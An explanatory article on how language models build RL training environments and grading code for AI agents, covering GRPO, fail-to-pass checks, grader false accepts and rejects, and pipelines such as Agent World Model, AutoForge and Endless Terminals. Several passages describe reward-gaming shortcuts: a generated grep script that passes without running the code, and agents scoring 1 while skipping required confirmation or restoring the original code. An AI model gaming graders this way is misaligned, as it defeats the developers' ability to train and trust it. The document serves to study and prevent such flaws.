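# How language models write training environments and grading code for AI agents

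## What an agent training environment is made of

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands or calls tools, reads the results and chooses its next step. Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely. Each attempt takes place in an environment, a software world such as a folder of files or a customer database, that a program can reset to the same condition each time. A second program, the grader, inspects the result and returns a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

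Since 2025 developers have had language models write these environments in bulk, including the starting data, the tools, the tasks and the grading code. They do this mainly because reinforcement learning uses far more tasks than people have written. The main risk is a mistake in the grading code. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns the reward, so the mistake becomes part of what the model learns.

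### Attempt, grade, update

During an attempt, a control program called the scaffold shows the model the instruction and the available tools. It carries out each tool call the model writes and adds the result to the model's context, until the model stops or runs out of steps. The grader then scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes this cycle for the team's largest open model, with a sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user as the environment.

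Many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for the update. The trainer runs one task several times from the same starting state and compares the attempts with each other. In the form that Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give, an attempt i with reward rᵢ receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ)

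where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the text and tool calls of that attempt more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. If two attempts out of eight pass, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round. This is why people who buy environments care so much about difficulty. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%.

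The reward is one number for the whole attempt, which may run to dozens of tool calls. Basic GRPO gives every step the same credit, including the useless and harmful ones. *UI-Mate* (Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, 2026), a report on an agent that operates desktop software, describes an optional component that shifts credit towards the steps that mattered. The final reward stays the same, so the grader still decides whether the attempt counts as a success.

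### The parts, in a small shop

Sources differ on what counts as part of a training environment. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) uses "gym" for the combination of task, executable environment and verifier (a common name for the grader). *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a technical blog post, also includes the scaffold. Someone building or checking a generated environment needs to attend to five parts: the starting state, the tools, the instruction, the grader and the reference solution. For example, a simulated shop with a very small database has all five.

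The starting state is the environment's data when the agent begins. The shop's database has a table of orders and a table of gift cards. Order 1042 is pending, and the customer has paid 40.00 for it. The same customer has only one gift card, number 7, with a balance of 10.00. The remaining rows are other customers' orders and cards. Every attempt begins with a fresh copy of this database, because attempts in a group are comparable only if they start from the same state.

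Tools are the functions through which the agent reads and changes the state. The shop needs four tools, which look up an order, look up a customer, cancel a pending order and credit a refund to a gift card. The tools also determine which business rules the software enforces and which it leaves to the agent. The shop follows the retail domain of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which was built to test customer-service agents and has 1,000 orders, 500 users and 15 tools. Some *τ-bench* tools return an error when a call breaks a rule, for example when the payment method does not belong to the user. But the cancellation tool in its airline domain does not check whether the traveller is entitled to cancel. The agent has to work that out from a written policy, so a grader that relies on the tools to block improper cancellations would miss them.

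The instruction is the request, such as "cancel order 1042 and refund it to the customer's gift card". The instruction and the starting state together make up a task. One environment can hold many tasks, and the same shop could be used for hundreds of requests. Barber and Denain found that simulated office applications often hold many tasks, while coding environments more commonly hold one each, because preparing another copy of a code repository takes little effort.

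The grader for this task receives a copy of the database from before the attempt and another from after it:

```python
def grade(before, after):
    expected = copy.deepcopy(before)
    expected["orders"][1042]["status"] = "cancelled"
    expected["gift_cards"][7]["balance"] += Decimal("40.00")
    return 1 if after == expected else 0
```

The comparison in the last line enforces three requirements. Order 1042 must have the status "cancelled", the balance of card 7 must have risen by exactly 40.00, and no other row may have changed. The steps the agent takes don't affect the grade, so it may look up the customer first or last, or read the order five times. The grader is sound for this instruction because only one final state of the database satisfies the request. If the customer held two gift cards, two final states would satisfy it, and this code would reject one of them.

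Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that only one outcome was possible. They ran a model on it, read the transcript and reworded the instruction, repeating this until they found no ambiguity. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and re-examined every task that the model seldom or never solved.

The reference solution is a stored solution that the grader should accept and that the agent never sees. Here it consists of two tool calls, one to cancel order 1042 and one to credit 40.00 to card 7. In a coding task it would be a patch. The solution shows that the task is possible with the tools provided, and a developer can run it to produce a final state for testing the grader.

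Some goals can't be checked by comparing databases. When the result is an explanation or a slide deck, developers often replace grading code with an LLM judge, a language model that assesses the work. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* treats these rewards as less work to write and easier to exploit than deterministic checks, and most of the pipelines it compares use executable checks where possible.

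### The minimum condition

Write R for the grader, E₀ for the starting state and E* for a state known to be correct, normally the one that the reference solution produces. A usable task must satisfy

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1.

The Hy Frontier Team requires that, for every task in its reinforcement-learning set, the tests fail on the untouched code and pass once the reference patch is in place. The team calls this the "execution invariant", and software developers call it fail-to-pass.

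The two halves of this condition detect different faults. If the grader returns 1 on the starting state, an agent can earn the reward by doing nothing, perhaps because the generated database already lists order 1042 as cancelled. If the grader returns 0 on the correct state, some part of the environment is broken or doesn't match the rest. The grader may look for a column that the database lacks, or the refund tool may crash. Testing both halves takes two runs of the grader and no human time, so the condition is a natural first test in a synthesis pipeline, the chain of model calls and checks that produces environments.

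The condition is a weak test, though, because it checks the grader on only two final states. Even the little shop has an enormous number of others, such as one where the refund is 4.00, or one where the refund is right but the agent has also cancelled order 1043. A grader that checked only whether order 1042 had the status "cancelled" would satisfy the condition.

A second weakness is that E* may be "known to be correct" only according to the model that wrote the instruction, the reference solution and the grader. If a person has checked the solution against the instruction, E* carries information from outside the pipeline. Without that check, suppose the model takes "refund" to mean a refund to the original payment card. Its reference solution credits that card and its grader expects the credit, so both halves of the condition hold even though the task punishes agents for following the instruction.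 The Hy Frontier Team calls this a "semantic blind spot" that the reference and the reward can share, and treats the invariant as evidence of internal consistency only.

The way an environment is built can close some of the gap. Noronha and colleagues compute the correct answer instead of relying on the one the generating model proposes. Their pipeline first builds the database and then runs the planned solution steps against it, so a figure the model misremembered cannot end up in the grader. A further pass looks for a second, equally defensible answer. Computing the answer protects against bad arithmetic and stale values, but less well against a plan that misreads the request, because the computation follows the plan.

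### False accepts and false rejects

A grader makes a false accept when it rewards work that does not do what the instruction asks, and a false reject when it rejects work that does. The minimum condition rules out one false accept, at E₀, and one false reject, at E*.

Both errors also occur with tests that people wrote, such as those in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks from real software projects. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) takes an example of a false reject from OpenAI's audit of that set. The issue asks for Python type hints to appear in diagrams that the tool pylint produces. The tests import a helper function by a specific name that the issue never mentions, so a patch that produces the requested diagrams without that helper fails. The same paper describes a false accept, in which a patch passes every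 designated test but breaks explicitly specified ordering, which those tests don't check.

Some false accepts can't be detected from the final state. The retail policy in *τ-bench* tells the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing an order. The grader compares databases and looks for required figures in the agent's replies, so an agent that processes a return without asking can still score 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but is not sufficient for success. The shop's grader would have the same flaw if its instruction required confirmation, and fixing it would mean checking the conversation as well as the database.

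Under the GRPO formula, the two errors affect training differently. If all eight attempts are wrong and the grader accepts one by mistake, the mean score is 0.125 and the accepted attempt receives an advantage of about +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each of the two honest successes in the earlier example. The fewer wrong attempts the grader accepts in such a group, the more strongly a single update reinforces each one. If the grader instead rejects every correct attempt, all eight score 0 and the group contributes nothing to training, which looks the same in the logs as a task that is too hard. For this reason, one founder told Barber and Denain that a pass rate of zero is suspect unless a second person has solved the task without seeing the answer.

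For the shop, three checks capture nearly everything a customer could mean by the request. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on rewards for coding agents, argues that every verifier is "only a proxy for human intent, never the intent itself". That seems right for open-ended software work but too pessimistic for the shop. Much of the skill in building environments lies in choosing tasks like the shop's, where the state fully records the intended result.

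### Why developers automated the work

According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, benchmarks for agents typically hold a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks, enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. For example, *τ-bench* has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and its successor τ²-bench added 114 in telecommunications, by the count in *MUA-RL* (2025). *Endless Terminals* (2026) describes the same shortage in tests of command-line work and presents a pipeline that generated 3,255 tasks without human annotation.

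Buying that many tasks from people is expensive. Barber and Denain heard prices of 200 to 2,000 dollars per task, plus about 20,000 dollars for a replica of an ordinary website and around 300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. At those rates, 3,255 tasks would cost between 0.65 and 6.5 million dollars, not including the environments. Noronha and colleagues report that generating a batch of 50 tasks costs 100 to 200 dollars, or 2 to 4 dollars per task. The prices cover different goods, and the lower one comes from the pipeline's developers, but the gap is wide enough to explain the interest in generated tasks. Quality still matters because training on a defective task wastes computing. The environment company Mechanize estimates that training uses about 2,400 dollars of computing per task, so a defective task that cost 3 dollars to write can waste several hundred times that amount.

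Hand-built sets also become too easy as models improve. In a test by Noronha and colleagues, 66.1% of 300 expert-written office tasks were easy for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that its average score on the task was at least 0.8 over eight attempts. A model that strong learns little from such tasks, and replacing them by hand means paying the experts again.

Generating environments with a model removes the shortage but makes mistakes harder to catch. In a hand-built benchmark, the person who writes the grader can notice that the instruction is vague or that the database makes the request impossible. When one model writes the world, the task and the grader, agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are correct, because all three may rest on the same misreading. Using different models from one family may not help much, since they are likely to share training data and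 interpret things in similar ways.

Developers respond by withholding information. In the pipeline of the Hy Frontier Team, one agent builds the starting and reference states, and another writes the grader from the task's specification without seeing how the first reached its solution. This stops the second agent from copying the reference, but two calls to similar models can still misunderstand a sentence in the same way. Noronha and colleagues had human inspectors check all 577 tasks they kept for their office experiments, but doing this for tens of thousands of tasks would bring back much of the labour that generation was meant to save.

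## Building a tool-use world: database, tools, tasks and grader

The shop with order 1042 is a small tool-use world, an environment in which the agent can act only by calling functions that read and change stored data. Airline booking, clinic scheduling and help desks fit the same pattern. To generate such a world, a synthesis pipeline has to choose a domain, design and fill the tables, write the tools, find a task the tools can accomplish, word the instruction and write the grader. Pipelines order these steps differently, and the order affects which mistakes go undetected.

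*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent World Model, a pipeline that produced 1,000 worlds and 10,000 tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues released the pipeline and the worlds, so readers can inspect each step. DeepSeek did not release the similar system behind its model DeepSeek-V3.2.

### From a list of names to a running server

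Wang and colleagues started with the names of 100 popular websites and had OpenAI's GPT-5 propose similar services. A classifier kept only services whose users create, read, update and delete records, which excluded news sites. A similarity check removed near-duplicates, and a cap on each category kept online shops from crowding out other categories. Some of the 1,000 scenarios are real products, such as the project tracker Jira, and others are invented, such as "ClinicPaws Veterinary Practice Suite".

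Next, before any database exists, the model writes ten tasks for each scenario, each specific enough to carry out without a follow-up question. These tasks are the requirements for the software. For example, if one task is to cancel an order, the world needs a table of orders with a status column. The model works out what all ten tasks need and writes the schema, which defines the tables, their columns and the links between them. The database uses SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file.

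The model fills the tables by listing what must already be true for each task and writing rows that make it true. For example, a task that updates a product's stock needs at least one product with stock to update.

GPT-5 writes the tools in two steps. It first specifies each tool's name, typed parameters and reply format, and then writes a Python file that implements them all. When Wang and colleagues generated the code directly, worlds with more than 30 tools often had inconsistent interfaces. A finished world has about 35 tools and 2,000 lines of code. The specification is the most expensive stage, at $23.74 of the $57.09 that the stages cost per 100 samples.

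At each stage, the pipeline runs what the model wrote. If it crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. The finished server passes if it starts, responds to a health check and lists its tools, so a server whose cancellation tool runs without errors but updates the wrong row would still pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the loop repairs runtime errors and does not check the logic more deeply.

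During training, each of 1,024 simultaneous attempts has its own server and its own copy of the database file, so resetting a world means restoring one file. The agent sees only two functions, one that lists the current world's tools and one that calls a tool by name, so it can work in any of the worlds without changes.

Other pipelines start with more material. According to Wang and colleagues, EnvScaler has built 191 worlds from existing sets of tasks. They suspect that those tasks overlap with τ²-bench, where EnvScaler's models do well, though they offer no direct evidence. A pipeline that starts from existing tasks can carry a benchmark's content into training.

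### Writing the task first or the solution first

Agent World Model doesn't produce reference solutions, so nobody can test the second half of the minimum condition, R(E*) = 1. Models of three sizes each failed between 23.7% and 28.2% of the tasks on every attempt over a full training run. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are hard. Some probably are, but an impossible task also scores zero every time, and two LLM judges that examined 100 of the worlds found bugs blocking 11.5% and 14.0% of the tasks.

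*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, starting from documents that describe a set of tools. A model writes the database's field names, without values, and the Python functions that use them. It then draws a graph with one node per tool and an arrow wherever one tool's output could serve as another's input. A random walk along the arrows gives a chain of calls. In the shop, the calls might look up the customer, look up the order, cancel it and credit a gift card.

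The model then invents the data and drafts a request to suit the chain. The pipeline fills in the arguments, runs the calls on the starting state S and stores the result, S*. A final pass cuts the request down to the information the agent needs. For example, the shop's request can omit the gift card number if looking up the customer returns it.

With this order, the builder knows the tools can do the task because the chain has already run, and S* supplies a reference without further work. The builder can also control difficulty by changing the chain. Cai and colleagues join two chains and remove redundant calls, such as searching for a customer by email after an earlier call has found that customer by name. They also insert reasoning steps, such as adding up the prices of several items.

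The weakness is that real customers don't start with a chain of functions. A random walk may cancel an order and then change its delivery address, and the model will write a request for that sequence, however odd it is. The request can also leave out details of the chain. If the walk credits a gift card but the request only mentions a refund, grading against S* penalises an agent that refunds the original payment card.

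*Agent-World* (2026), a separate project from Renmin University of China and ByteDance despite the similar name, uses both orders. Its solution-first method resembles *AutoForge*'s, but each arrow has a weight of 3 if the second tool strictly needs the first one's output, 2 if the output is useful but available elsewhere, and 1 if the tools are unrelated. The walk favours heavy arrows. To make tasks harder, the developers raise the share of light ones, so that the next step no longer follows obviously from the last reply.

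In its task-first method, a model writes the request, then writes a Python script that fulfils it by calling the tools, and repairs the script until it runs. The script's output becomes the reference answer. Because a script can contain loops and conditions, it can handle requests that a fixed chain cannot, such as "send a reminder for every overdue invoice unless the customer has already replied". Under both methods, an agent then attempts the task five times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least two attempts succeed.

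The script method looks like the better choice for someone building a pipeline. The request starts from something a user might want, and the script still shows that the tools can produce a result. Like the minimum condition, the script does not rule out the shared misreading. The two-in-five filter helps only partly, because the solver can make the same mistake, and the filter also removes the hardest sound tasks.

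*ASTRA* (2026), from Beike Language and Intelligence, goes further and starts from the answer. A model breaks a question into smaller questions with known answers and writes a Python tool for each step that needs one. The pipeline accepts a tool if its output contains the known answer, so a function that returned this answer for any input would also pass. A later step makes the test stricter by merging similar tools. For example, it combines two tools that report the weather in different cities into one, which must return the right answer for each city. The method suits questions better than requests to change something, because it starts from facts to look up.

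Builders can also make a task harder after they have its solution. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with simple tasks that need one known call, such as fetching Tesla's share price. The researchers then add similar tools that don't help, refer to the company indirectly, or put the tool's reply inside a long system log. The correct call and answer stay the same, so the original check still works. If they replace the reply with a connection error, the agent should report the failure instead of giving a price, and an LLM judge has to assess the response.

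### Three ways to grade the result

Cai and colleagues use the same rule as the shop's grader and compare the whole final state with S*. This can fail an agent over differences that don't matter. For example, if cancelling an order requires a written reason, "changed my mind" and "no longer needed" produce different states. The rule also fails on chains that only read data. They leave S* identical to S, so the rule alone would reward an agent that does nothing. Such tasks need a check on the agent's answer.

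In *AutoForge*, a second language model plays the customer and reveals information as the agent asks for it. If this simulated customer invents a detail or leaves one out, the agent can fail an attempt because of that error. Cai and colleagues have an LLM find these attempts and exclude them before the trainer computes the advantages.

Wang and colleagues let code collect the evidence and leave the verdict to an LLM judge. A generated function queries the database from before the attempt and the one from after it, and returns what it finds. For the shop it could look like this:

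```python
def evidence(initial_db, final_db):
    old = sqlite3.connect(initial_db)
    new = sqlite3.connect(final_db)
    status = "SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 1042"
    balance = "SELECT balance_cents FROM gift_cards WHERE id = 7"
    return {
        "status_before": old.execute(status).fetchone()[0],
        "status_after": new.execute(status).fetchone()[0],
        "credit_cents": new.execute(balance).fetchone()[0]
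                        - old.execute(balance).fetchone()[0],
        "expected_credit_cents": 4000,
    }
```

The judge receives this output, written criteria for success and failure, and the full record of the attempt. It labels the attempt "completed" (which earns 1), "partially completed" (0.1), "agent error" (0) or "environment error" (0). The function above doesn't query order 1043, so if the agent cancelled that order too, the judge would have to detect the cancellation from the record.

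Wang and colleagues defend the judge with examples. In one, an agent had to create a routine, and the database looked the same before and after. A code-only grader that required a change would have failed the attempt, but the judge accepted it because the record showed that the request had succeeded. In another, a misleading tool error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the wrong event. Every later call succeeded, so a judge with only the record might have passed the attempt, but the database query showed that the intended event had not changed.

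The first example is less persuasive than the second. If the routine already existed at the start, the task violated R(E₀) = 0, and running a code-only grader once at build time could have caught this.

Models trained with both code and a judge as graders scored higher overall than models trained with code-only grading on all three benchmarks, at all three model sizes. But these worlds contain bugs, and a judge is most useful when the software misbehaves, so the advantage might shrink in worlds with fewer bugs. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 judge 100 attempts five times each, and for 9.2% of them the five verdicts were not unanimous on whether the task was complete. This test measured the judge's consistency but not its accuracy, because it included no human verdicts to compare with.

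*ASTRA* has no final database to compare, so its reward counts answers. If a question has n parts and the agent solves m of them in c tool calls, the reward is the harmonic mean of m/n and m/c, which simplifies to

reward = 2m / (n + c).

Solving all four parts in four calls earns a score of 1. Solving all four in eight calls earns 0.67, while solving only three in four calls earns 0.75. The formula discourages wasted calls, as its designers intended, but here it also ranks an unfinished attempt above a finished one.

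### Real code or simulated replies

Agent World Model, *AutoForge* and *Agent-World* run real code when the agent calls a tool. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) replaces this code with a language model. Each tool is a written description of its parameters, error messages and output. When the agent calls a tool, a program first checks the format of the call. The model then checks conditions such as whether the end date precedes the start date, and writes a reply consistent with a short record of the situation, which might include whether a flight still has seats.

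The argument for simulating tools is that it allows a wider range of them. Castellani and colleagues have 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments, compared with 35,062 tools in Agent World Model. Adding a simulated tool requires only a description, and the tool can do more than keep records. One of their examples, a calculator for option prices, is weak because the Black–Scholes formula takes only a few lines of code. A better example is a tool that decides whether a return qualifies under a shop's policy, since a programmer would have to spell out the policy in code.

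The drawback of simulating tools is that some replies are wrong. Castellani and colleagues checked 200 replies by hand and found 94% correct. They also simulated 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools run on real code, and the simulated replies matched the real ones in 151 of 161 calls, again 94%. Their example of a return and refund takes eight calls. If each reply is right 94% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 61% of eight-call attempts contain no wrong reply. The test calls were deliberately awkward, so ordinary use probably produces fewer errors.

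Errors of this kind are especially harmful under GRPO, because if the simulator answers the same call differently in two attempts of a group, some of the difference in their rewards is luck. Wang and colleagues also trained models with GPT-5 simulating the replies for the same tasks and tools. The models trained on real code scored higher overall on every benchmark and at every size. The researchers were testing their own method, but the result is consistent. Simulation also requires a model call at every step.

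Castellani and colleagues used their simulator to generate example attempts and trained models to predict the text. They did not use it for reinforcement learning, where an occasional wrong reply from the simulator would probably do more harm. *ASTRA* makes a similar division. For supervised examples it simulates tools for which only documentation is available, and makes 20% of those calls fail on purpose. For reinforcement learning it runs code. This division seems right on the present evidence.

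### Invented or mined data

Agent World Model's data is tidy and sparse. An average world holds 129 rows in 18.5 tables, or about seven rows per table. With so few rows, an agent can often read a whole table at once, without having to learn to search, filter or page through results.

*Agent-World* argues that the web already has plenty of structured data, so models need not invent it. Its pipeline collects themes from a public directory of tool servers, tool documentation and product requirement documents. For each theme, an agent with a search engine, a browser and a code interpreter gathers data, saves it as a database and expands the database over several rounds. A coding agent then writes tools for the database and unit tests for the tools, and the pipeline keeps tools that pass more than half of their tests. The collection has 1,978 environments, with files in formats including JSON,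 CSV, SQL and HTML.

Mined data has the irregularities of real records, and because it comes from outside the model that writes the tasks, it reduces the risk that one misconception affects the whole environment. Invented data is easier to fit to a task. If a request needs a customer with two gift cards and an expired order, a model can write those rows, while a pipeline that mines data is limited to the records it finds. With mined data, an agent may also remember a real fact, such as the location of a company's headquarters, and never call the tool that returns it.

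*Agent-World* reports better results than Agent World Model for models of the same size. But its models first had supervised training on 40,000 attempts by a stronger model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Until someone tests that effect separately, invented data seems the natural choice for tasks that change records, and mined data for tasks that search and analyse them.

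### Websites and phone apps

An agent that uses a browser or a phone needs a working interface as well as a database. Real sites are poor places to train because the agent might disturb other users, nobody can reset the sites, and the grader can't see their databases. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, gave a coding agent screenshots of 149 real websites and had it build working copies. The coding agent clicks through each copy in a browser and fixes what is broken. Building a copy and generating about 50 tasks for it takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average.

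Each copy comes with a Python library that can query the site's data directly. For every task, a model writes a validation program that uses this library. One task is to find the name and price of the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio. The program runs this search, which confirms that the task is possible, and the grader uses the result as the expected answer.

Four graduate students checked a sample of the graders and judged 76% correct. In the most common fault, the reset script refilled the database with random data without preserving the random seed, so the apartments changed and the stored answer was out of date. Rerunning the validation program fixes this, but a builder can avoid the problem by restoring a saved copy of the data, as Wang and colleagues do.

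In *PhoneWorld*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) build Android apps from screenshots and recordings of people using real ones. They count how often users visit each type of page and move between pages, and note what each action changes, such as a favourited item appearing in the user's collection. A coding agent then writes the app, starting with the most visited pages, and a person tests the result. In an audit of four apps, the copies could display pages that account for 97.7% of recorded visits, but reproduced the functions of pages that account for only 73.0%.

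That gap makes it risky to write instructions without looking at the app, because a request may depend on a button that does nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore write the goal, the path and the success condition together. The goal can mention only items in the app's fixed content, and the path can use only controls that the specification supports. The success condition must be checkable from the agent's answer or from the part of the database that actions can change. Their database graders look for records that satisfy the task's conditions. This is less strict than comparing whole database states, but if the conditions only require the right item to be in the cart, an agent that also adds three wrong ones will pass.

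## Building software and terminal tasks

Unlike an agent in a tool-use world, a programming agent works in a whole operating system, where it can edit any file and run any command. Graders for software tasks use tests, small programs that call the code or open a file and compare the result with the expected one. These graders can't compare the final state with a stored copy, as the shop's grader does, because two developers can fix the same bug with different code.

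The environment is usually a container, an isolated operating system with its own files and programs that can be started fresh for each attempt. A short script, often a Dockerfile, builds it. Some pipelines fill their containers from the history of real software projects, and others have a model generate all the contents.

### Turning merged changes into tasks

Contributors to open-source projects propose changes through pull requests, each with a title and a description, which the project's maintainers review and may merge into the code. A merged bug fix supplies much of a task. The code from before the merge is the starting state, and the accepted change is the reference solution, so E* comes from outside the model that builds the task.

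Builders sort the tests into two groups. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes after the fix, so it checks the behaviour the task asks for. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after the fix, so it catches an agent that breaks existing behaviour, such as logins, while fixing refunds. The grader returns 1 only if every test in both groups passes on the agent's version. One fail-to-pass test is therefore enough to give the old code a score of 0, or R(E₀) = 0.

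Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, applied this to 6 million pull requests from 5,200 Python repositories (a repository is a project's code and its history) and produced 100,000 tasks. They left out every repository in SWE-bench Verified to keep the test set out of the training data. Their system, Scale-SWE, splits the work among three agents.

The first agent gets the project to run. Python projects have no common installation procedure, so the agent reads the documentation and configuration files, tries commands and resolves version conflicts. A model then condenses the successful commands into a Dockerfile. Doing this for every pull request would cost too much, so the pipeline does it for at most ten per repository. It runs the tests for each remaining pull request in the container built for the pull request with the closest number, and drops it if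 they fail. On average a repository yields 19 tasks.

The second agent writes tests, because many repositories have too few. It reads the description and the changed lines, explores the code, runs its draft tests in the container and revises them. The median task has 2 fail-to-pass tests and 68 pass-to-pass tests, so most of a typical grader's tests check that nothing else broke, and only a few check that the agent did what the task asked.

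The third agent writes the instruction. The original pull request description is a poor substitute, because its author usually wrote it after the fix and may reveal the solution, and many good pull requests have no description. The third agent also sees the tests. A fail-to-pass test may call a function that doesn't exist in the old code, as in the pylint example, so the instruction has to name any new function the tests need. But because the instruction follows the tests, it will probably repeat the mistake if the second agent misread the change.

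*SWE-Universe* (2026), a pipeline that aims at millions of environments, has one building agent write a grading script. The pipeline runs the script on the buggy code and the fixed code and returns the results so that the agent can correct it. An agent under this pressure can find a shortcut. Suppose the real fix added a status check to the shop's code:

```bash
if grep -q 'order.status != "pending"' shop/orders.py; then
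  echo PASS
else
  echo FAIL
fi
```

This script prints FAIL for the old code and PASS for the fixed code, so it meets the minimum condition without running the shop. It would reject a correct fix that writes the check differently and accept a broken fix that has the line in a comment. *SWE-Universe* adds a detector that rejects such scripts while the agent is still building.

### Breaking working code on purpose

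*SWE-smith* (2025), an older method, creates tasks without pull requests. It starts from a project whose tests pass, inserts a bug and keeps the result as a task if some tests now fail. The failing tests become the fail-to-pass set, the rest become the pass-to-pass set, and the original code is the reference solution. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports 59,000 tasks in the collection.

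Inserting bugs into working code takes little setup per task because one container can serve hundreds of bugs and the project's own tests do the grading. A bug can become a task only if an existing test catches it. Every task is a repair, whereas merged changes also include new features. The builder must also remove the undamaged version from the container, including any copy in the project's history, or the agent can restore it. CLI-Gym, another set in Ivison and colleagues' comparison, applies the same idea by breaking a working installation instead of the code.

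### Inventing a terminal task from nothing

Much command-line work, such as sorting out log files or setting up a server, produces no pull requests. *Endless Terminals* creates training environments for this kind of work in four stages, with models writing everything.

In the first stage, the pipeline picks a category (such as log analysis), a complexity level and a scenario. A model then writes an instruction and a set of notes. The notes record the exact file contents, paths and expected results, and the agent never sees them. For example, the instruction might be "count the failed logins per user in auth.log and write them to failed.csv as user,count with no header line, highest count first". The notes would contain the text of the log and the two correct rows.

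The second stage produces the container and a test of its starting state. The pipeline builds the container and runs the test inside. If it fails, the model sees the error and tries again, for up to three rounds, after which the pipeline discards the task. The third stage produces the final test, which must fail on the untouched container. For the login task, the two tests could look like this:

```python
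# before the agent starts
def test_start():
    log = Path("/home/user/auth.log").read_text()
    assert log.count("FAILED") == 4
    assert not Path("/home/user/failed.csv").exists()

# after the agent stops
def test_final():
    rows = Path("/home/user/failed.csv").read_text().split()
    assert rows == ["mara,3", "ben,1"]
```

The starting-state test catches a container that lacks the log file, which would make the task impossible.

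The pipeline stores no reference solution to show that the final test can pass. Instead, in the fourth stage, OpenAI's model o3 attempts the task 16 times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt passes.

The hidden notes make the final test exact, but the test can then include a requirement that the agent was never given. For example, if the instruction left out "with no header line", an agent that added a sensible header would fail.

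The designers concede that their tasks are more like programming-contest problems than the vague requests people make. The tasks have also become easy. When Ivison and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 250 of them, it solved 92% on the first attempt.

### Choosing the topic, the difficulty and the grader

Ivison and colleagues built 13,565 terminal environments by drawing each task's attributes from nine lists. The lists cover the domain, the type of skill, several specific skills, the user's role, the programming language, the length of the task, the kinds of command it needs, the type of input file and the type of grader. One draw might call for a security task in Rust that takes 30 to 60 commands, with the user as an "incident responder investigating a 3am page". Gemini 3 Pro then writes the Dockerfile, files, instruction and tests together. Some tasks include an image, a recording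 or a compiled program, which the agent must examine with ordinary command-line tools.

Most earlier sets compare the agent's output with a fixed text. Ivison and colleagues use five kinds of grader:

| Grader | The attempt passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | the output equals a stored text | a file matches a reference copy |
| Metric threshold | a measured value reaches a limit | a program runs at least 1.3 times faster |
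| Benign and malicious corpora | the solution blocks every harmful input and keeps every harmless one | a filter stops attacks and leaves normal text alone |
| Fuzz equivalence | the agent's program and a reference program agree on N random inputs | a rewrite of a compiled program |
| Multi-protocol | a running service answers real requests correctly | a web or mail server |

A filter that blocks everything would pass a test made only of attacks. The grader with two corpora rejects such a filter because it also tests harmless inputs. Many generated tests lack this protection. For example, a test that only checks whether a program meets a speed threshold would accept a fast program that gives wrong answers.

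Fuzz equivalence catches more faulty programs when it uses more inputs. If a program fails on a fraction q of random inputs, it passes all N comparisons with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. With q at 1%, a grader that uses 100 inputs accepts the program about 37% of the time, and one that uses 1,000 almost never does. Random inputs may still miss an important bug that affects only rare cases, such as dates on 29 February, because q is then close to zero.

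An LLM judge rated most first drafts of these graders too weak, and a model rewrote them before release. The resulting tasks are harder than those in *Endless Terminals*. Gemini 3 Flash solved 49% of a sample on the first attempt and 60% within eight. Some of the other 40% may be impossible, because Ivison and colleagues chose not to test whether a strong model could solve each task. Instead, training skips tasks that every attempt fails.

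### Starting from questions people have answered

*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes its task topics from people's questions on sites such as Stack Overflow, their data-analysis notebooks on Kaggle and a published set of shell commands. It uses votes and accepted answers to select reliable items. One agent turns each item into a draft, and a second agent writes the container, instruction, reference solution and tests.

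One of their examples starts from a programmer who wanted to convert a date such as "Mon Mar 14 16:02:37 GMT 2011" in Java. The accepted answer gives the right pattern for reading it, and the answer to a linked question points out that Java's calendar counts January as month 0. The agents built a task around these two facts, which make the task hard, and invented the program, the log and the tests. The program should count events per month but has two bugs. It crashes because it uses the wrong date pattern, and once the agent solving the task fixes that, every month number in the report is one too low. The tests check, among other things, that the report has five lines, that no month is numbered 00 and that April 2011 has three events.

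Shen and colleagues tighten the minimum condition by requiring every test to fail on the starting state. They need this because their reward is the share of tests that pass, plus 0.2 if all of them do. Such partial credit would work badly on mined tasks. In Scale-SWE, the average task has 209 pass-to-pass tests out of about 215, so an agent that did nothing would get about 97% of the partial credit.

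### Why the whole task has to change together

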